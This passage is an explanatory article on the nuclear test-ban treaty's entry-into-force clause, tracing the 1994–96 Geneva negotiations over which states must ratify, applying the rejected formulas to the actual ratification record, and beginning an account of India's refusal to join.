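# India's blocking of the nuclear test-ban treaty, and whether a treaty should name the states that must ratify it

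## How a treaty takes effect, and what the test-ban treaty requires

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits every nuclear explosion, military or civilian, in any environment. Negotiators drafted it in Geneva between 1994 and 1996. The United Nations General Assembly adopted it on 10 September 1996, and states began signing it on 24 September. Thirty years later, 188 states have signed it and 179 have ratified it, but it is still not in force because one of its articles requires ratification by all 44 states named in an annex. Nine of the 44 have no ratification in place, including India, which said during the negotiations that it would not join.

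When a treaty's value depends on a handful of powerful states, letting it take effect without them may mean that it binds only the countries whose conduct matters least. But requiring all of them to ratify it lets any one of them block it by doing nothing.

### From a text to a binding treaty

Adoption, signature, ratification and entry into force are separate events, and much confusion about the test ban comes from treating them as one. Adoption settles the treaty's wording but does not bind any state. Signature shows that a state intends to join. The state later ratifies the treaty by formally accepting its obligations, usually after its legislature has voted. Ratification counts internationally once the state has given a document called the instrument of ratification to the treaty's depositary, or official record-keeper, which for the test ban is the UN Secretary-General.

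A state may ratify a treaty years after signing it, or never. President Clinton signed the test-ban treaty for the United States on the day it opened for signature, but the Senate voted against ratification in 1999, and the country has still not ratified it. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement that sets out the general rules for treaties, a signatory must refrain from acts that would defeat a treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. Our World in Data's *Status of countries regarding the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2026) is nearly right to define "signed" as accepting a treaty without a legal commitment, but it omits this duty.

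A treaty becomes legally binding on the states that have ratified it when it enters into force. Until then, even those states are not fully bound by it. Britain and France ratified the test-ban treaty on 6 April 1998, but it has still not entered into force.

Every treaty therefore needs a rule for when it takes effect. If the text contains none, then under the Vienna Convention the treaty enters into force once all the states that negotiated it have consented to be bound. That condition is very hard to meet when dozens of states negotiated the treaty, so drafters usually set a lower requirement, such as a fixed number of ratifications.

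A treaty that took effect with its first two ratifiers could bind a state while its rival remained free to test. Suppose two rivals would each rather that neither tested than that both did, but each considers stopping alone the worst outcome. Neither will ratify if doing so binds it at once and leaves the other free. Each can ratify if the treaty takes effect only after both have done so, because its promise restricts it little until then. Ratifying under this condition amounts to saying "I will if you will", so each state wants the condition to cover whichever others it worries about.

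A more mundane reason is that a treaty with its own inspectorate needs enough members to pay for it and staff its committees. The test-ban treaty divides the organisation's costs among the parties and provides for an Executive Council of 51 member states, drawn in fixed numbers from six regions, so twenty ratifiers could not fill the seats.

### What the treaty prohibits

The Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (1996) gives the treaty's full text. The core obligations are in the two paragraphs of Article I. A party may not explode a nuclear weapon as a test or set off "any other nuclear explosion", and it must stop anyone else from doing so wherever it has jurisdiction or control. It also may not cause, encourage or take part in such an explosion by anyone else.

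The treaty bans "any other nuclear explosion" as well as weapon tests, so that a state could not set off a device and describe it as excavation. Ten years after the treaty enters into force, a conference of the parties may consider permitting underground explosions for peaceful purposes. The conference would have to agree by consensus, and then pass an amendment with no party voting against it. Because the treaty has not entered into force, the ten years have not begun and this exception is not yet available.

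The treaty does not define a nuclear explosion. Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), reports that the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) all take it to mean any test that produces a self-sustaining fission chain reaction. Mukhatzhanova and Alvira (2026), in *Key Issues for the 2026 NPT Review Conference*, call this a "zero-yield" ban, meaning that even the smallest such explosion is prohibited. Experiments that stop short of such a chain reaction remain lawful, as do computer simulation and the possession of weapons. When Iran signed the treaty, it objected that a ban on explosions alone only partly restricted the development of weapons.

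The Partial Nuclear Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground. It was largely a response to public alarm about fallout. *30 years later* (2026), by International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW), recounts that all the nuclear-weapon states went on testing underground to develop new weapons. States carried out an estimated 1,377 underground tests between 1964 and 1996. The 1996 treaty would prohibit testing altogether rather than just change where it took place. This partly explains why governments cared so much more in 1996 about who else would be bound.

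### The consensus rule in Geneva

Governments negotiated the test-ban treaty in the Conference on Disarmament, a standing body in Geneva that had about sixty members by mid-1996. The Conference decides by consensus, which means it can adopt a text without a vote as long as no member formally objects. A government that dislikes a text can let it pass by staying silent, but any single member can block it by objecting.

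The rule covers procedure as well as substance, so a member can block the opening of talks as easily as their result. For example, according to the history of the test-ban treaty by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the Conference first set up a subsidiary body on the subject in 1982, but disagreement over that body's mandate held up progress for years. Substantive negotiation began only in January 1994.

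In the summer of 1996 India withheld its consent to the finished text, so the other governments took it to the General Assembly in New York, which decides by majority vote. The Assembly adopted the text over India's objection, but India could still keep the treaty from taking effect by refusing to ratify it, because the text required India's ratification.

### Article XIV, paragraph by paragraph

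That requirement is in Article XIV. Its first paragraph is a named-state clause, meaning an entry-into-force clause that requires every state on a list to ratify. The treaty enters into force 180 days after all 44 states listed in Annex 2 have deposited their instruments of ratification, "but in no case earlier than two years after its opening for signature". Other states that ratify will be bound once the treaty is in force, but their ratifications don't count toward bringing it into force. Each listed state's ratification counts equally, so Peru's counted as much as an American one would, and the treaty still could not enter into force with 43 of the 44.

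Under the two-year minimum, the treaty could take effect on 24 September 1998 at the earliest. For it to take effect that day, all 44 states would have had to deposit their instruments of ratification by late March 1998. Four had done so by then (Japan, Peru, Slovakia and Austria), according to the dates in Overheid.nl's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database.

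Under paragraph 2, if the treaty has not entered into force three years after it opened for signature, a majority of the states that have ratified may ask the depositary to convene a conference. The treaty's wording is clumsy: the three years run from "the date of the anniversary" of the opening for signature, which governments read as the third anniversary. The conference examines how far the listed states have met the requirement and decides by consensus what measures "consistent with international law" might speed up ratification. By the third anniversary, 22 of the 44 listed states had ratified, and the first conference met in Vienna in 1999.

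This paragraph gives the ratifiers little power. They may study the problem and urge the missing states to act, but the paragraph does not empower them to remove a state from the list or bring the treaty into force among themselves. It contains no waiver, a provision that would let ratifying states set aside an unmet condition. Because the ratifiers must decide by consensus, any one of them can block even a modest measure.

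Under paragraph 3 the process repeats at later anniversaries until the treaty enters into force. UNODA lists thirteen such conferences between 1999 and 2023. Paragraph 4 invites all signatories to attend as observers, so the United States and China may attend but have no right to take part in the decision. Paragraph 4 does not entitle India, which has not signed, to an invitation.

Under paragraph 5, if a state ratifies after the treaty has entered into force, the treaty takes effect for that state 30 days after it deposits its instrument of ratification. The same applies to accession, a single act that replaces signature and ratification for states that did not sign in time. Article XIII allows accession only once the treaty is in force. Until then, a state that wants to join must sign and ratify, which it may do on the same day.

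Article XV forbids reservations to the treaty's articles and annexes, so a hesitant listed state cannot ratify while exempting itself from the parts it dislikes. This makes the ratification condition harder to meet. Article IX lets any party withdraw on six months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. Nothing in the treaty would end it if one of the 44 left after it took effect, which weakens the assurance that requiring all 44 to ratify can offer. A state that ratified because its rival had to ratify too might have to choose, six months after the rival's notice, between staying in without the rival and leaving as well.

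### How the annex arrives at 44 names

Annex 2 opens with a description of the states that belong on it, then gives the names. To qualify, a state had to pass three tests:

- It was a member of the Conference on Disarmament on 18 June 1996.
- It formally took part in the Conference's 1996 session.
- It appeared in Table 1 of either of two reference books from the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects and promotes civil nuclear energy: the April 1996 edition of *Nuclear Power Reactors in the World*, or the December 1995 edition of *Nuclear Research Reactors in the World*.

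The criteria pick out states with reactors and do not mention nuclear weapons. The reasoning was that a country able to run a reactor has some of the means to make a bomb. The negotiators preferred this to simply naming the states they were worried about. Because a research reactor was enough, the list extends well beyond the countries with nuclear power stations and includes Bangladesh, Peru and Zaire. States also had to be members of the Conference, so the list leaves out Lithuania, Slovenia and the Czech Republic, which had nuclear power stations in 1996 but were not members. Kenya and Mongolia were members but had no reactor, so they are not on the list either.

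The result includes all five nuclear-weapon states, as well as India, Israel and Pakistan. The negotiators called these three the threshold states because they could make nuclear weapons and had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The description explains how the list was drawn up, but the list itself is fixed. Article XIV refers to the states named in Annex 2, so a country is not added if it builds its first reactor or removed if it shuts down its last one. The states that have ratified cannot yet use the treaty's amendment procedure to revise the annex, because Article VII makes that procedure available only after entry into force.

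### The count in 2026

CTBTO (2026) gives the official figures. CTBTO stands for the organisation the treaty would create, but in practice it refers to the Preparatory Commission, the Vienna body that builds and runs the verification system until the treaty takes effect. In July 2026 it counted 188 signatures and 179 ratifications. The 44 states that must ratify the treaty before it can take effect stand as follows.

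| Position of the Annex 2 states | Number | States |
|---|---|---|
| Ratified | 35 | All those not named below |
| Signed, no ratification in place | 6 | China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia, United States |
| Not signed | 3 | India, North Korea, Pakistan |

Of the six states in the middle row, only Russia has ever ratified the treaty. It did so in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023, though it remains a signatory, as Mukhatzhanova and Alvira note.

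Of the 188 signatories, 179 have ratified the treaty, which leaves nine that have not. Nine Annex 2 ratifications are also missing, but from a different set of states. The nine signatories that have not ratified are the six in the table plus Nepal, Somalia and Yemen, whose ratifications the clause does not require. The nine holdouts, the states whose required ratification is missing, are the same six plus the three Annex 2 states that have not signed.

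Tonga signed and ratified the treaty on 7 July 2026, becoming the 179th and most recent state to ratify, as CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT, completing Treaty universalisation in Pacific region* (2026) announced. In October the Arms Control Association still counted 188 signatures and nine key states missing. Tonga is not in Annex 2, so its ratification did not bring entry into force any closer. The last listed state to ratify was Indonesia, in February 2012. By the dates in the Dutch database, 23 states have ratified since, none of them on the list. Russia's withdrawal has reduced the number of listed states that have ratified from 36 to 35.

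## Choosing the states that must ratify: the formulas considered from 1994 to 1996

The negotiators considered many formulas for entry into force before settling on the list of 44 states in Annex 2. By early 1995 they already had a dozen to consider, according to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament group that followed the talks in Geneva. They kept devising more until the end of June 1996.

Negotiators had little doubt about which states mattered, because a test ban would change the military plans of eight: the five nuclear-weapon states and the three threshold states, India, Israel and Pakistan. Almost every other government had already promised never to acquire a nuclear explosive, or had no nuclear industry to make one with. The negotiators disagreed about whether all eight should have to ratify before the treaty took effect, and about how to write such a condition without naming them.

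Much of what outsiders know about that argument comes from Rebecca Johnson, who watched the talks for the Acronym Institute. She later wrote a history of them, *Unfinished Business* (2009), for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, and interviewed the chairman and the British, Russian and Chinese ambassadors. She thought the final clause was a mistake, so she writes about the governments that pressed for it as a critic.

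For two years hardly anyone worked on the question of which states would have to ratify the test-ban treaty. In the talks on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, governments had agreed on the entry-into-force clause at the end without much trouble, and most diplomats expected the same this time.

### Numbers and lists

The simplest option was to require a set number of ratifications from any states, as the Chemical Weapons Convention did with 65. Australia led the governments that wanted to copy this rule. Australia and Indonesia suggested 60 ratifications for the test ban, and Japan suggested 30. Under such a rule, no single state can hold up a treaty and no state gets special treatment. Its supporters expected to bring in the remaining countries afterwards by political pressure.

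Sir Michael Weston, the British ambassador, objected in January 1994 that requiring only a certain number of ratifications would not guarantee that any of the countries Britain considered necessary would join. This was arithmetically correct, since sixty-five states with no reactors could have brought the treaty into force.

Sweden's draft treaty of December 1993 met part of the objection by requiring 40 ratifications, including those of the five nuclear-weapon states. The United States held a similar position throughout, that the treaty should enter into force after some number of ratifications, such as 40 or 65, so long as the five had ratified. This formula did not require the threshold states to ratify.

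Russia, Britain, France and China wanted the treaty to require ratification by the three threshold states, India, Israel and Pakistan. Naming them alongside the five recognised nuclear-weapon states was awkward, because it might seem to recognise them as nuclear-weapon states too. The four governments therefore looked for a neutral description that would cover all eight.

Russia proposed in February 1994 that 65 states be required to ratify, including every state that the International Atomic Energy Agency recorded as having reactors or a nuclear research programme. Britain and France proposed requiring ratification by all members of the Conference on Disarmament, reasoning that a government that has agreed to a text by consensus ought to ratify it. India and Pakistan were already members, and Israel would become one when the Conference expanded to about sixty. China's paper of June 1994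 combined the two ideas and would have required ratification by every Conference member and by every state with a reactor.

The expansion then stalled because the United States would not let Iraq in. By the end of 1994 Britain and France had switched to the reactor list, which named 68 states. The Americans disliked this list because including the eight states that mattered meant giving sixty others a veto, an objection that applies to every list of this kind.

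### Ways around a missing state

The United States saw that its fellow nuclear powers would insist on a list, so it suggested two ways to make the requirement less strict. Under the first, the treaty would take effect when 95% of the listed states had ratified. Under the second, if the treaty was still not in force two years after it opened for signature, the states that had ratified could hold a waiver conference and decide to set the unmet condition aside, provided they included all five nuclear-weapon states. UNIDIR's history reconstructs both ideas from conversations with diplomats at the time, since the Americans may never have put them in writing.

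Many delegations liked the conference but objected to the proviso. Mexico called it "multi-hostage taking", because any one of the five could prevent the conference from starting. China complained that the proviso discriminated against the five by singling them out. Mexico's point is stronger for a drafter, because a waiver is meant to get past a state that won't ratify, and this one did not work against the five states whose refusal would matter most.

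Australia proposed a different formula, based on the 1967 treaty that made Latin America a nuclear-weapon-free zone. The clause would list the states that must ratify, but each ratifying state could waive that condition for itself and be bound by the treaty at once. Other delegations answered that the test ban depended on a shared monitoring system, and that individual waivers would not ensure that anyone built, ran and paid for it.

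In February 1996 Iran and Australia each tabled a complete model treaty, a week apart, and both combined a list with a way out:

- Iran took the reactor list of 68 states and required 65 of them. Delegates saw at once that the three absentees could be nuclear-weapon or threshold states.
- Australia listed the 75 states that were members or observers of the Conference, with a waiver conference after two years and no American proviso. The states that had ratified could decide by themselves to go ahead.

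Pakistan opposed any waiver. The Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1996), a report on the state of the negotiations that April, explains why. If Pakistan had ratified and India had not, a majority of the other ratifying states could vote the treaty into force, and Pakistan would have to choose between leaving it and accepting a ban that left India free to test. The report also points to a flaw in Australia's version, which allowed for only one conference. If the ratifying states met and decided to wait for a nuclear power that had not ratified, they could not meet again to waive the requirement.

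Austria proposed provisional application, under which states agree to apply a treaty, or parts of it, before it enters into force. Under its proposal, two years after the first ratification, the states that had ratified could vote to apply the treaty provisionally and decide among themselves how to pay for verification. The United States objected most strongly, arguing that a treaty without full legal force could not oblige a suspected violator to admit inspectors. Others asked what would happen to a state that had ratified the treaty but voted against applying it provisionally.

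Some delegations suggested that a state worried about a rival could attach a condition to its own ratification, so that the treaty would not bind it until that rival had also ratified. Pakistan could have done this with India, and Egypt with Israel. The idea is attractive because it links only the states concerned and gives no state a veto over everyone else, but no delegation formally proposed it. In January 1996, India had proposed that the treaty take effect only after all its parties had committed to eliminating nuclear weapons within ten years, which the nuclear-weapon states would not consider.

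### Britain's wording aimed at eight states

On 4 March 1996 the British delegation decided to make plain which states it had in mind. It suggested that the treaty should require ratification by those states on the reactor list that had no "legally binding treaty obligation" to refrain from making or obtaining nuclear weapons. The wording excluded every state that had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a non-nuclear-weapon state and every state that belonged to a regional nuclear-weapon-free zone, as Brazil did, which left eight.

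Negotiators could not simply name the eight states, because several governments objected. Japan and South Africa feared that the clause would create a new legal category of nuclear states and weaken the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Egypt and other Arab governments would accept nothing that seemed to legitimise Israel's weapons. Israel, which neither confirms nor denies having any, would accept being listed among forty-odd states with reactors, but not among only eight. India objected to being singled out, and China supported India's objection. Some of the nuclear-weapon states did not want to be grouped with states they considered lower in rank.

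Only Pakistan was enthusiastic. It could have signed and ratified knowing that the treaty would not bind it until India had ratified too. Britain never formally tabled the wording, so Pakistan itself added it to the negotiators' running draft.

The longer lists that survived have added to the number of states holding up the treaty. Of today's nine holdouts, six belong to the eight. The other three, Egypt, Iran and North Korea, are on Annex 2 only because it selects states by their reactors and their seats in the Conference. From the drafter's point of view, requiring Egypt and Iran to ratify added obstacles and no benefit, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty already forbade them to acquire nuclear weapons. North Korea is harder to judge because it too was a party to that treaty in 1996, so the British wording would have left it out, but it has since withdrawn and tested nuclear weapons.

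### The 37 hosts of monitoring facilities

A meeting on 23 May 1996 ended without a favourite formula. Five days later Jaap Ramaker, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the negotiating committee that year, issued a complete draft treaty. For the article on entry into force, he chose a formula that no delegation had formally proposed. The treaty would take effect once it had been ratified by the 37 states responsible for a primary seismic station or a radionuclide laboratory. These facilities are part of the International Monitoring System, the treaty's worldwide network for detecting nuclear explosions.

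Accounts differ on whether Britain or Canada came up with the idea of requiring ratification by the states that would host parts of the verification system. The reasoning was that a government that agrees to host part of the system has already partly committed itself to the treaty.

Dutch officials recalled that Russia and China had refused to negotiate on any chairman's text that did not require all eight states to ratify. Ramaker feared that if a nuclear-weapon state rejected his first draft, the talks would have to start over. He later said in an interview for the UNIDIR history that he meant the formula as a placeholder. Because it had never appeared in the running draft, no delegation regarded it as its own, and he hoped it would provoke negotiators into finding something better.

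Mexico quickly objected that the list gave a veto to small states that had taken no part in the negotiations. The scientists who had designed the network did not want its stations drawn into a legal dispute. Two more countries then offered stations, which showed that a technical list meant to change was badly suited to be a fixed legal condition. India withdrew its stations in protest. The United Nations' *Disarmament Conference Hears Statements on New Draft Text of Test-Ban Treaty* (1996) reports that the chairman admitted there was "no clear-cut solution acceptable to all", but added that several delegations had shown interest in the 37-state formula.

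Grigori Berdennikov, the Russian ambassador, then announced that Russia was satisfied with the article and regarded it as final. China and Pakistan also endorsed it. Ramaker's placeholder already gave one side what it wanted, so that side now had no reason to bargain.

### The staggered compromise of 20 June

Ramaker tried to reopen the matter on 20 June with a two-page working paper, numbered WP.334. It kept the strict condition but gave it a time limit:

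1. For the first five years, the treaty would enter into force only if every state with a primary seismic station or a radionuclide laboratory had ratified.
2. If that had not happened after five years, but at least 75 states of any kind had ratified, the treaty would enter into force automatically, five years and 180 days after it opened for signature.
3. Any state that had ratified could stop the automatic step by asking for a conference. Only ratifying states could take part, and they could bring the treaty into force by a two-thirds majority.
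4. A ratifying state that disagreed with the decision could defer. The treaty would then not bind it until all the original states had ratified, or until it changed its mind.

Earlier waiver proposals had required the ratifying states to act, whereas under WP.334 the treaty would take effect if they did nothing. The difference matters because governments find it easier to let something happen than to vote for it over the protests of an important country. The right to defer was meant for Egypt and Pakistan, which could have ratified without any risk that the treaty would bind them before it bound Israel or India.

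The formula would also have given the states that wanted a strict list five years to prove that it worked, a reasonable trial, as the Acronym Institute argued in a 1997 account of the talks. No state outside the treaty, however powerful, could have stopped the last three steps.

The paper still failed. Russia, China, Britain and Pakistan rejected it outright. India, the United States, Israel and Japan showed interest, but it was complicated and reached them only eight days before Ramaker's deadline for finishing the treaty. It also used the list of station hosts, which most delegations had come to dislike. UNIDIR's history suggests that a version based on the reactor list or on membership of the Conference might have succeeded if Ramaker had put it in his May draft. This is plausible for the undecided governments but less so for Britain, whose objection was unrelated to the choice of list.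 The British government told Parliament that the treaty would be fully effective only if all the nuclear-capable states were parties, and that the chairman's formula did not meet this requirement.

On the evening of 26 June, Antonio de Icaza, the Mexican ambassador who moderated the talks on this clause, called a meeting to discuss the paper. Weston and the Indian ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, quarrelled. Weston also told the Germans and Japanese, who opposed the strict clause, that the treaty was really about the eight and that other countries were there to pay for it. Japan then warned that it would not keep paying for the Preparatory Commission if the treaty took unreasonably long to enter into force.

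After that, few delegations wanted to discuss WP.334, and de Icaza seems to have taken their silence for a lack of support. He went back to the article in the May draft and asked each delegation in turn whether it could accept that text. Only India said no, but several diplomats added that they would have preferred something more flexible. They had apparently understood him to be asking only whether their capitals had instructed them to oppose the article, so their answers did not show which formula had the most support.

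### How the list came to have 44 names

With two days left, several delegations returned to the idea of listing all the members of the Conference, which had at last expanded on 17 June, and adding a waiver. The United States thought sixty states were too many. Russia, China and Britain still opposed any waiver.

Ramaker dropped the station hosts and combined the two older lists. China had once proposed requiring ratification by all members of the Conference and all states with reactors. Ramaker required it only from states in both groups, which reduced the total to 44. States also had to have participated in the 1996 session, which excluded Yugoslavia, which the Conference had barred from taking part, and Iraq. The United States had asked for Iraq's exclusion so that Saddam Hussein could not gain leverage by threatening not to ratify. The drafters thus understood that a listed state could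 use its position as leverage, and they prevented Iraq from doing so in the same text that required India's ratification.

Ramaker revived a Canadian suggestion for a "political conference" in place of a waiver, and this became the conference in paragraph 2 of Article XIV. To get even this accepted, its supporters had to say on the record that it was not a waiver conference, and Ramaker gave an assurance that it could not lead to Security Council sanctions. Some delegates called it a "handwringing conference".

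He tabled the new text on 28 June and declared the negotiations over. According to the records of the Conference on Disarmament, France had told the Conference shortly before that it would adopt his earlier draft, but that the formula for entry into force "has to be adapted". At least three of the delegations whose bridging proposals went into Article XIV opposed requiring all eight states to ratify, because they feared losing the treaty altogether.

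The Conference on Disarmament's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on a Nuclear Test Ban* (16 August 1996) records that few governments liked the result. Forty delegations, including all five nuclear-weapon states, said in a joint statement that they supported the text, though none was "fully satisfied" with it. Mexico called the entry-into-force article the treaty's most serious shortcoming because it contained no waiver, and Colombia questioned whether the article was viable. Ramaker reported that he had spent much time on the clause that summer but could not bring governments closer, since "every solution seemed to create a new problem".

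### Why Russia, China and Britain insisted

All three governments gave the same public reason. They regarded the test ban as a way of stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, and no other treaty restrained the threshold states. In their view, a test ban without India, Israel and Pakistan would restrict the nuclear-weapon states without addressing proliferation. This is a serious reason to press India to join, but it does not explain a clause that holds up everyone else's obligations until India ratifies. Such a delay makes sense only if India would mind being the cause of it, or if a partial ban would be worse than none.

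Britain's theory, as Weston explained it, was that a strict clause would reassure Pakistan, which would sign, and that India would then find it unbearable to stand alone outside the treaty. Years later he said that Pakistan had promised the British government it would join if the clause made India's accession a condition. The plan therefore relied on a promise that Pakistan could make and then break without losing anything. The clause included this condition, but Pakistan did not sign. When the General Assembly adopted the treaty, Pakistan's ambassador said that Pakistan would wait until its regional situation allowed it to sign. Weston said that day that he was very disappointed.

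Other governments found the British position hard to understand, since India's absence posed no obvious threat to Britain. One senior European diplomat called Article XIV "Britain's Revenge", and some observers guessed that the British were getting back at the United States. Weston confirmed that the Ministry of Defence, rather than the Foreign Office, was behind the refusal to compromise. UNIDIR's history notes that this is consistent with the guess, but it is equally consistent with the ministry not wanting a test ban. Malcolm Rifkind, foreign secretary in 1996, had opposed one as defence secretary.

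China wanted equal standing among the five, and it did not want India to become a serious nuclear competitor. Its ambassador, Sha Zukang, confirmed afterwards that binding the threshold states had been a very important aim. He never said the treaty's success depended on it, though he did say that about on-site inspections and peaceful nuclear explosions, and China made large concessions on both.

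Russia's motive is less clear, since India posed little threat to it. The Russians may have calculated that China, the country they needed, would not join without India. They also seem to have valued the treaty chiefly as a way to place legal obligations on the threshold states, which were unlikely to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Critics suspected that some of these governments wanted the credit for signing a test ban together with a clause that would prevent it from ever binding them. Ghose said so in July 1996, arguing that if countries insisted on listing India, "then those countries did not want the Treaty to enter into force".

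The suspicion was best supported in China's case. Sha had told the Conference in September 1995 that China would stop testing once the treaty had entered into force, so a strict enough clause might have let it continue indefinitely. Zou Yunhua, a Chinese colonel who later wrote about the talks, acknowledged that China wanted "at least a few more tests". Yet China carried out its last test on 29 July 1996 and began a moratorium the next day, two months before it signed. All three governments also bargained hard over how inspections would work and who would sit on the treaty's council. A government that expected the treaty to stay on paper would have had little reason to make concessions on these points. Britain ratified in 1998 and Russia in 2000, although a different British government had taken office by then, so Britain's ratification is weak evidence of what it intended in 1996. On balance,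 the governments more likely misjudged the clause than planned its failure. The question remains open only for China, which has never ratified.

One report casts doubt on whether the three would have rejected a looser text. A former State Department official said in 2002 that Russia had sent the United States a memo at the height of the deadlock. It proposed that if the Conference could not finish by September 1996, the five nuclear-weapon states should conclude the treaty among themselves, sign it, and then open it to everyone else. The United States wanted a treaty negotiated by all and did not pursue the proposal. If the report is true, Russia was willing to accept a test ban without waiting for India, and Ramaker might have risked a more flexible clause in May.

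The evidence for the memo is weak because it comes from a single unnamed official describing a reportedly classified document. Berdennikov recalled hearing "something" of the kind but had not seen the memo and seemed to doubt that it was genuine. Ramaker had never heard of it. Even a genuine memo would be limited evidence, because a fallback planned in case the negotiations collapsed might not have been acceptable while they continued. Berdennikov maintained in 2001 that Russia could not have compromised.

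Britain did soften its position. President Clinton raised the clause with Prime Minister John Major around the time of the G7 summit on 27–29 June, and British officials in Lyon, where the summit was held, telephoned Weston to tell him to be more flexible. By then Ramaker was closing the talks.

That call came late because the United States had neglected the issue. The Acronym Institute records that the five nuclear-weapon states met every week in 1996 and that entry into force was one of their subjects. But the Americans cared far more about inspections, because they thought the Senate would reject a treaty with weak ones. They tried and failed to win Russian and Chinese concessions on inspections by bargaining over entry into force. They did not publicly oppose the list of 37 until the last days of June. In early July the administration decided that the 44-state text was safer than a new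 round of talks in which the whole treaty might collapse. Clinton's delegation told the Conference on Disarmament that he had endorsed the text on 26 July and called on its members to forward it to the United Nations "without change".

### The formulas against the ratification record

Carlson (2019) calls the result an "exceptionally difficult entry into force formula", but several of the rejected formulas would have been no easier to meet. The table below applies the formulas to the dates on which states deposited their ratifications, taken from the Dutch government's treaty database. It keeps the final text's 180-day delay and counts Russia as a ratifier from June 2000 until its withdrawal in 2023.

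| Formula | Suggested by | Result on the actual record | Entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any 30 states | Japan | Reached 19 March 1999 | 15 September 1999 |
| Any 60 states | Australia, Indonesia | Reached 12 July 2000 | 8 January 2001 |
| Any 65 states | India, in August 1996 | Reached 20 September 2000 | 19 March 2001 |
| 40 states including the five | Sweden; similar to the US position | At most three of the five | Never |
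| 95% of a list, applied to the 44 | United States | 42 needed, at most 36 | Never |
| 65 of the 68 reactor states | Iran | At least five always missing | Never |
| The eight | Britain | At most three of the eight | Never |
| WP.334: 75 states after five years | Ramaker | 81 on 24 September 2001 | 23 March 2002, unless a state asked for a conference |
| All 44 | Final text | At most 36 | Never |

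Every formula that required only a set number of ratifications, from any states, would have brought the treaty into force within five years of signature. In August 1996 India proposed a threshold of 65, as a last alternative to a clause naming it among the states that must ratify. Gabon's ratification would have met that threshold.

Sweden's formula, which looked moderate in 1993, would have failed whatever India did. Forty states had ratified by July 1999, but the formula also needed the United States and China, which have never ratified, so the treaty would still not be in force. Those two states would also have kept the American waiver conference from meeting. A list of only the five nuclear-weapon states is much shorter than Annex 2, but on this record it would have blocked the treaty too.

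A rule requiring 95% of the 44 states to ratify would have failed because it allowed too few absences. Ninety-five per cent of 44 is 41.8, so 42 states would have had to ratify and only two could have stayed out. The number staying out never fell below eight, its level between 2012 and 2023. A rule of 80% would have required 36 ratifications. Indonesia's, on 6 February 2012, was the 36th and would have brought the treaty into force that August. A rule of 75% would have brought it into force in March 2005. Iran's rule, which allowed three absences from a list of 68, would also have failed, because China, India, Israel, Pakistan, the United States and Iran itself have not ratified.

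Under WP.334 the strict condition would have lapsed on 24 September 2001. Uganda had become the 75th state to ratify in March of that year, and 81 states had ratified by the deadline. If none of them had objected, the treaty would have taken effect in March 2002. If one had, a conference of the 81 states would have needed 54 votes to go ahead, and the objector could have deferred. Egypt and Pakistan, the states for which Ramaker designed the right to defer, would not have been at the conference because neither had ratified.

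The Australian and Austrian proposals each depended on a conference's decision, so we can tell only when each conference could have met. Australia's waiver conference could have met from 24 September 1998, and Austria's conference on provisional application from 10 October 1998. On both dates 21 states had ratified, including Britain and France, and such a small group might well have preferred to wait.

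These dates help show how serious Weston's objection is. If any 65 ratifications had been enough, the treaty would have bound Britain, France and Russia in March 2001, but none of the other five states that mattered. No formula in the table would have stopped India's and Pakistan's tests in May 1998, because the final text ruled out entry into force before September of that year. A numerical formula would, however, have produced a working treaty with inspections, a council and most of the world's governments as parties. Leaving would also have been harder. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 to "mirror" the American position, as the Arms Control Association notes. If the treaty had been in force, Russia would have had to follow the withdrawal procedure in Article IX.

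The exercise has a serious limit, because governments knew about Article XIV when they decided whether to sign and ratify. A state that ratified in 1998 could be confident that the treaty would not bind it soon. If the treaty had only required a certain number of ratifications, Russia in June 2000 would have faced a ban that was about to bind it but not the United States or China, and it might well have held back. Without Britain, France and Russia, the 65th ratification would have come on 30 November 2000, which hardly changes the date, but the ban would have included no nuclear-weapon state. The prospect of the treaty taking effect could also have encouraged states to ratify. The Clinton administration won the Senate's consent to the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 by warning that it was about to take effect without the United States.

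With a looser text, some states might never have signed. China signed a treaty that required India's ratification, and nobody can say whether it would have signed one that didn't. A looser text also might not have reached signature, because Russia, China and Britain could each have blocked it in the Conference on Disarmament, as India blocked the strict one.

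## Finding out whether a named state will accept: why India refused

Since the treaty could not take effect without India, its drafters needed to know whether India would ratify it and, if not, whether it would still let other states adopt it. By 26 June 1996 Indian diplomats had said that India would not join, and had warned against making its ratification a condition. Two days later Jaap Ramaker, the chairman of the talks, presented the list of 44 states, which included India.

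### Support for a test ban, 1954 to 1995

Jawaharlal Nehru, India's prime minister, called for a "standstill agreement" on nuclear testing on 2 April 1954, a month after an American hydrogen bomb test had exposed a Japanese trawler to radiation. *India and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (Mistry 1998) covers Indian policy from that appeal to India's own tests in 1998. India signed and ratified the Partial Nuclear Test Ban Treaty in 1963, a year after losing a war to China. In 1974 it exploded a nuclear device, which it called peaceful. In 1978 Prime Minister Morarji Desai proposed a programme to reduce nuclear stockpiles and achieve a comprehensive test ban within ten years.

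By 1996 India had been linking a test ban to a disarmament timetable for eighteen years, but it had not insisted on getting both or neither. In 1985 India and five other states called a test ban a major step in its own right and offered to set up verification equipment on their territories.

In 1993 India, the United States and more than a hundred other countries co-sponsored the General Assembly resolution that called for negotiations. When the talks opened, India's ambassador, Satish Chandra, asked for a permanent ban on every nuclear test, however small. Indonesia, Iran and Nigeria wanted to go further by closing the test sites or prohibiting experiments that stop short of an explosion, but India did not ask for either.

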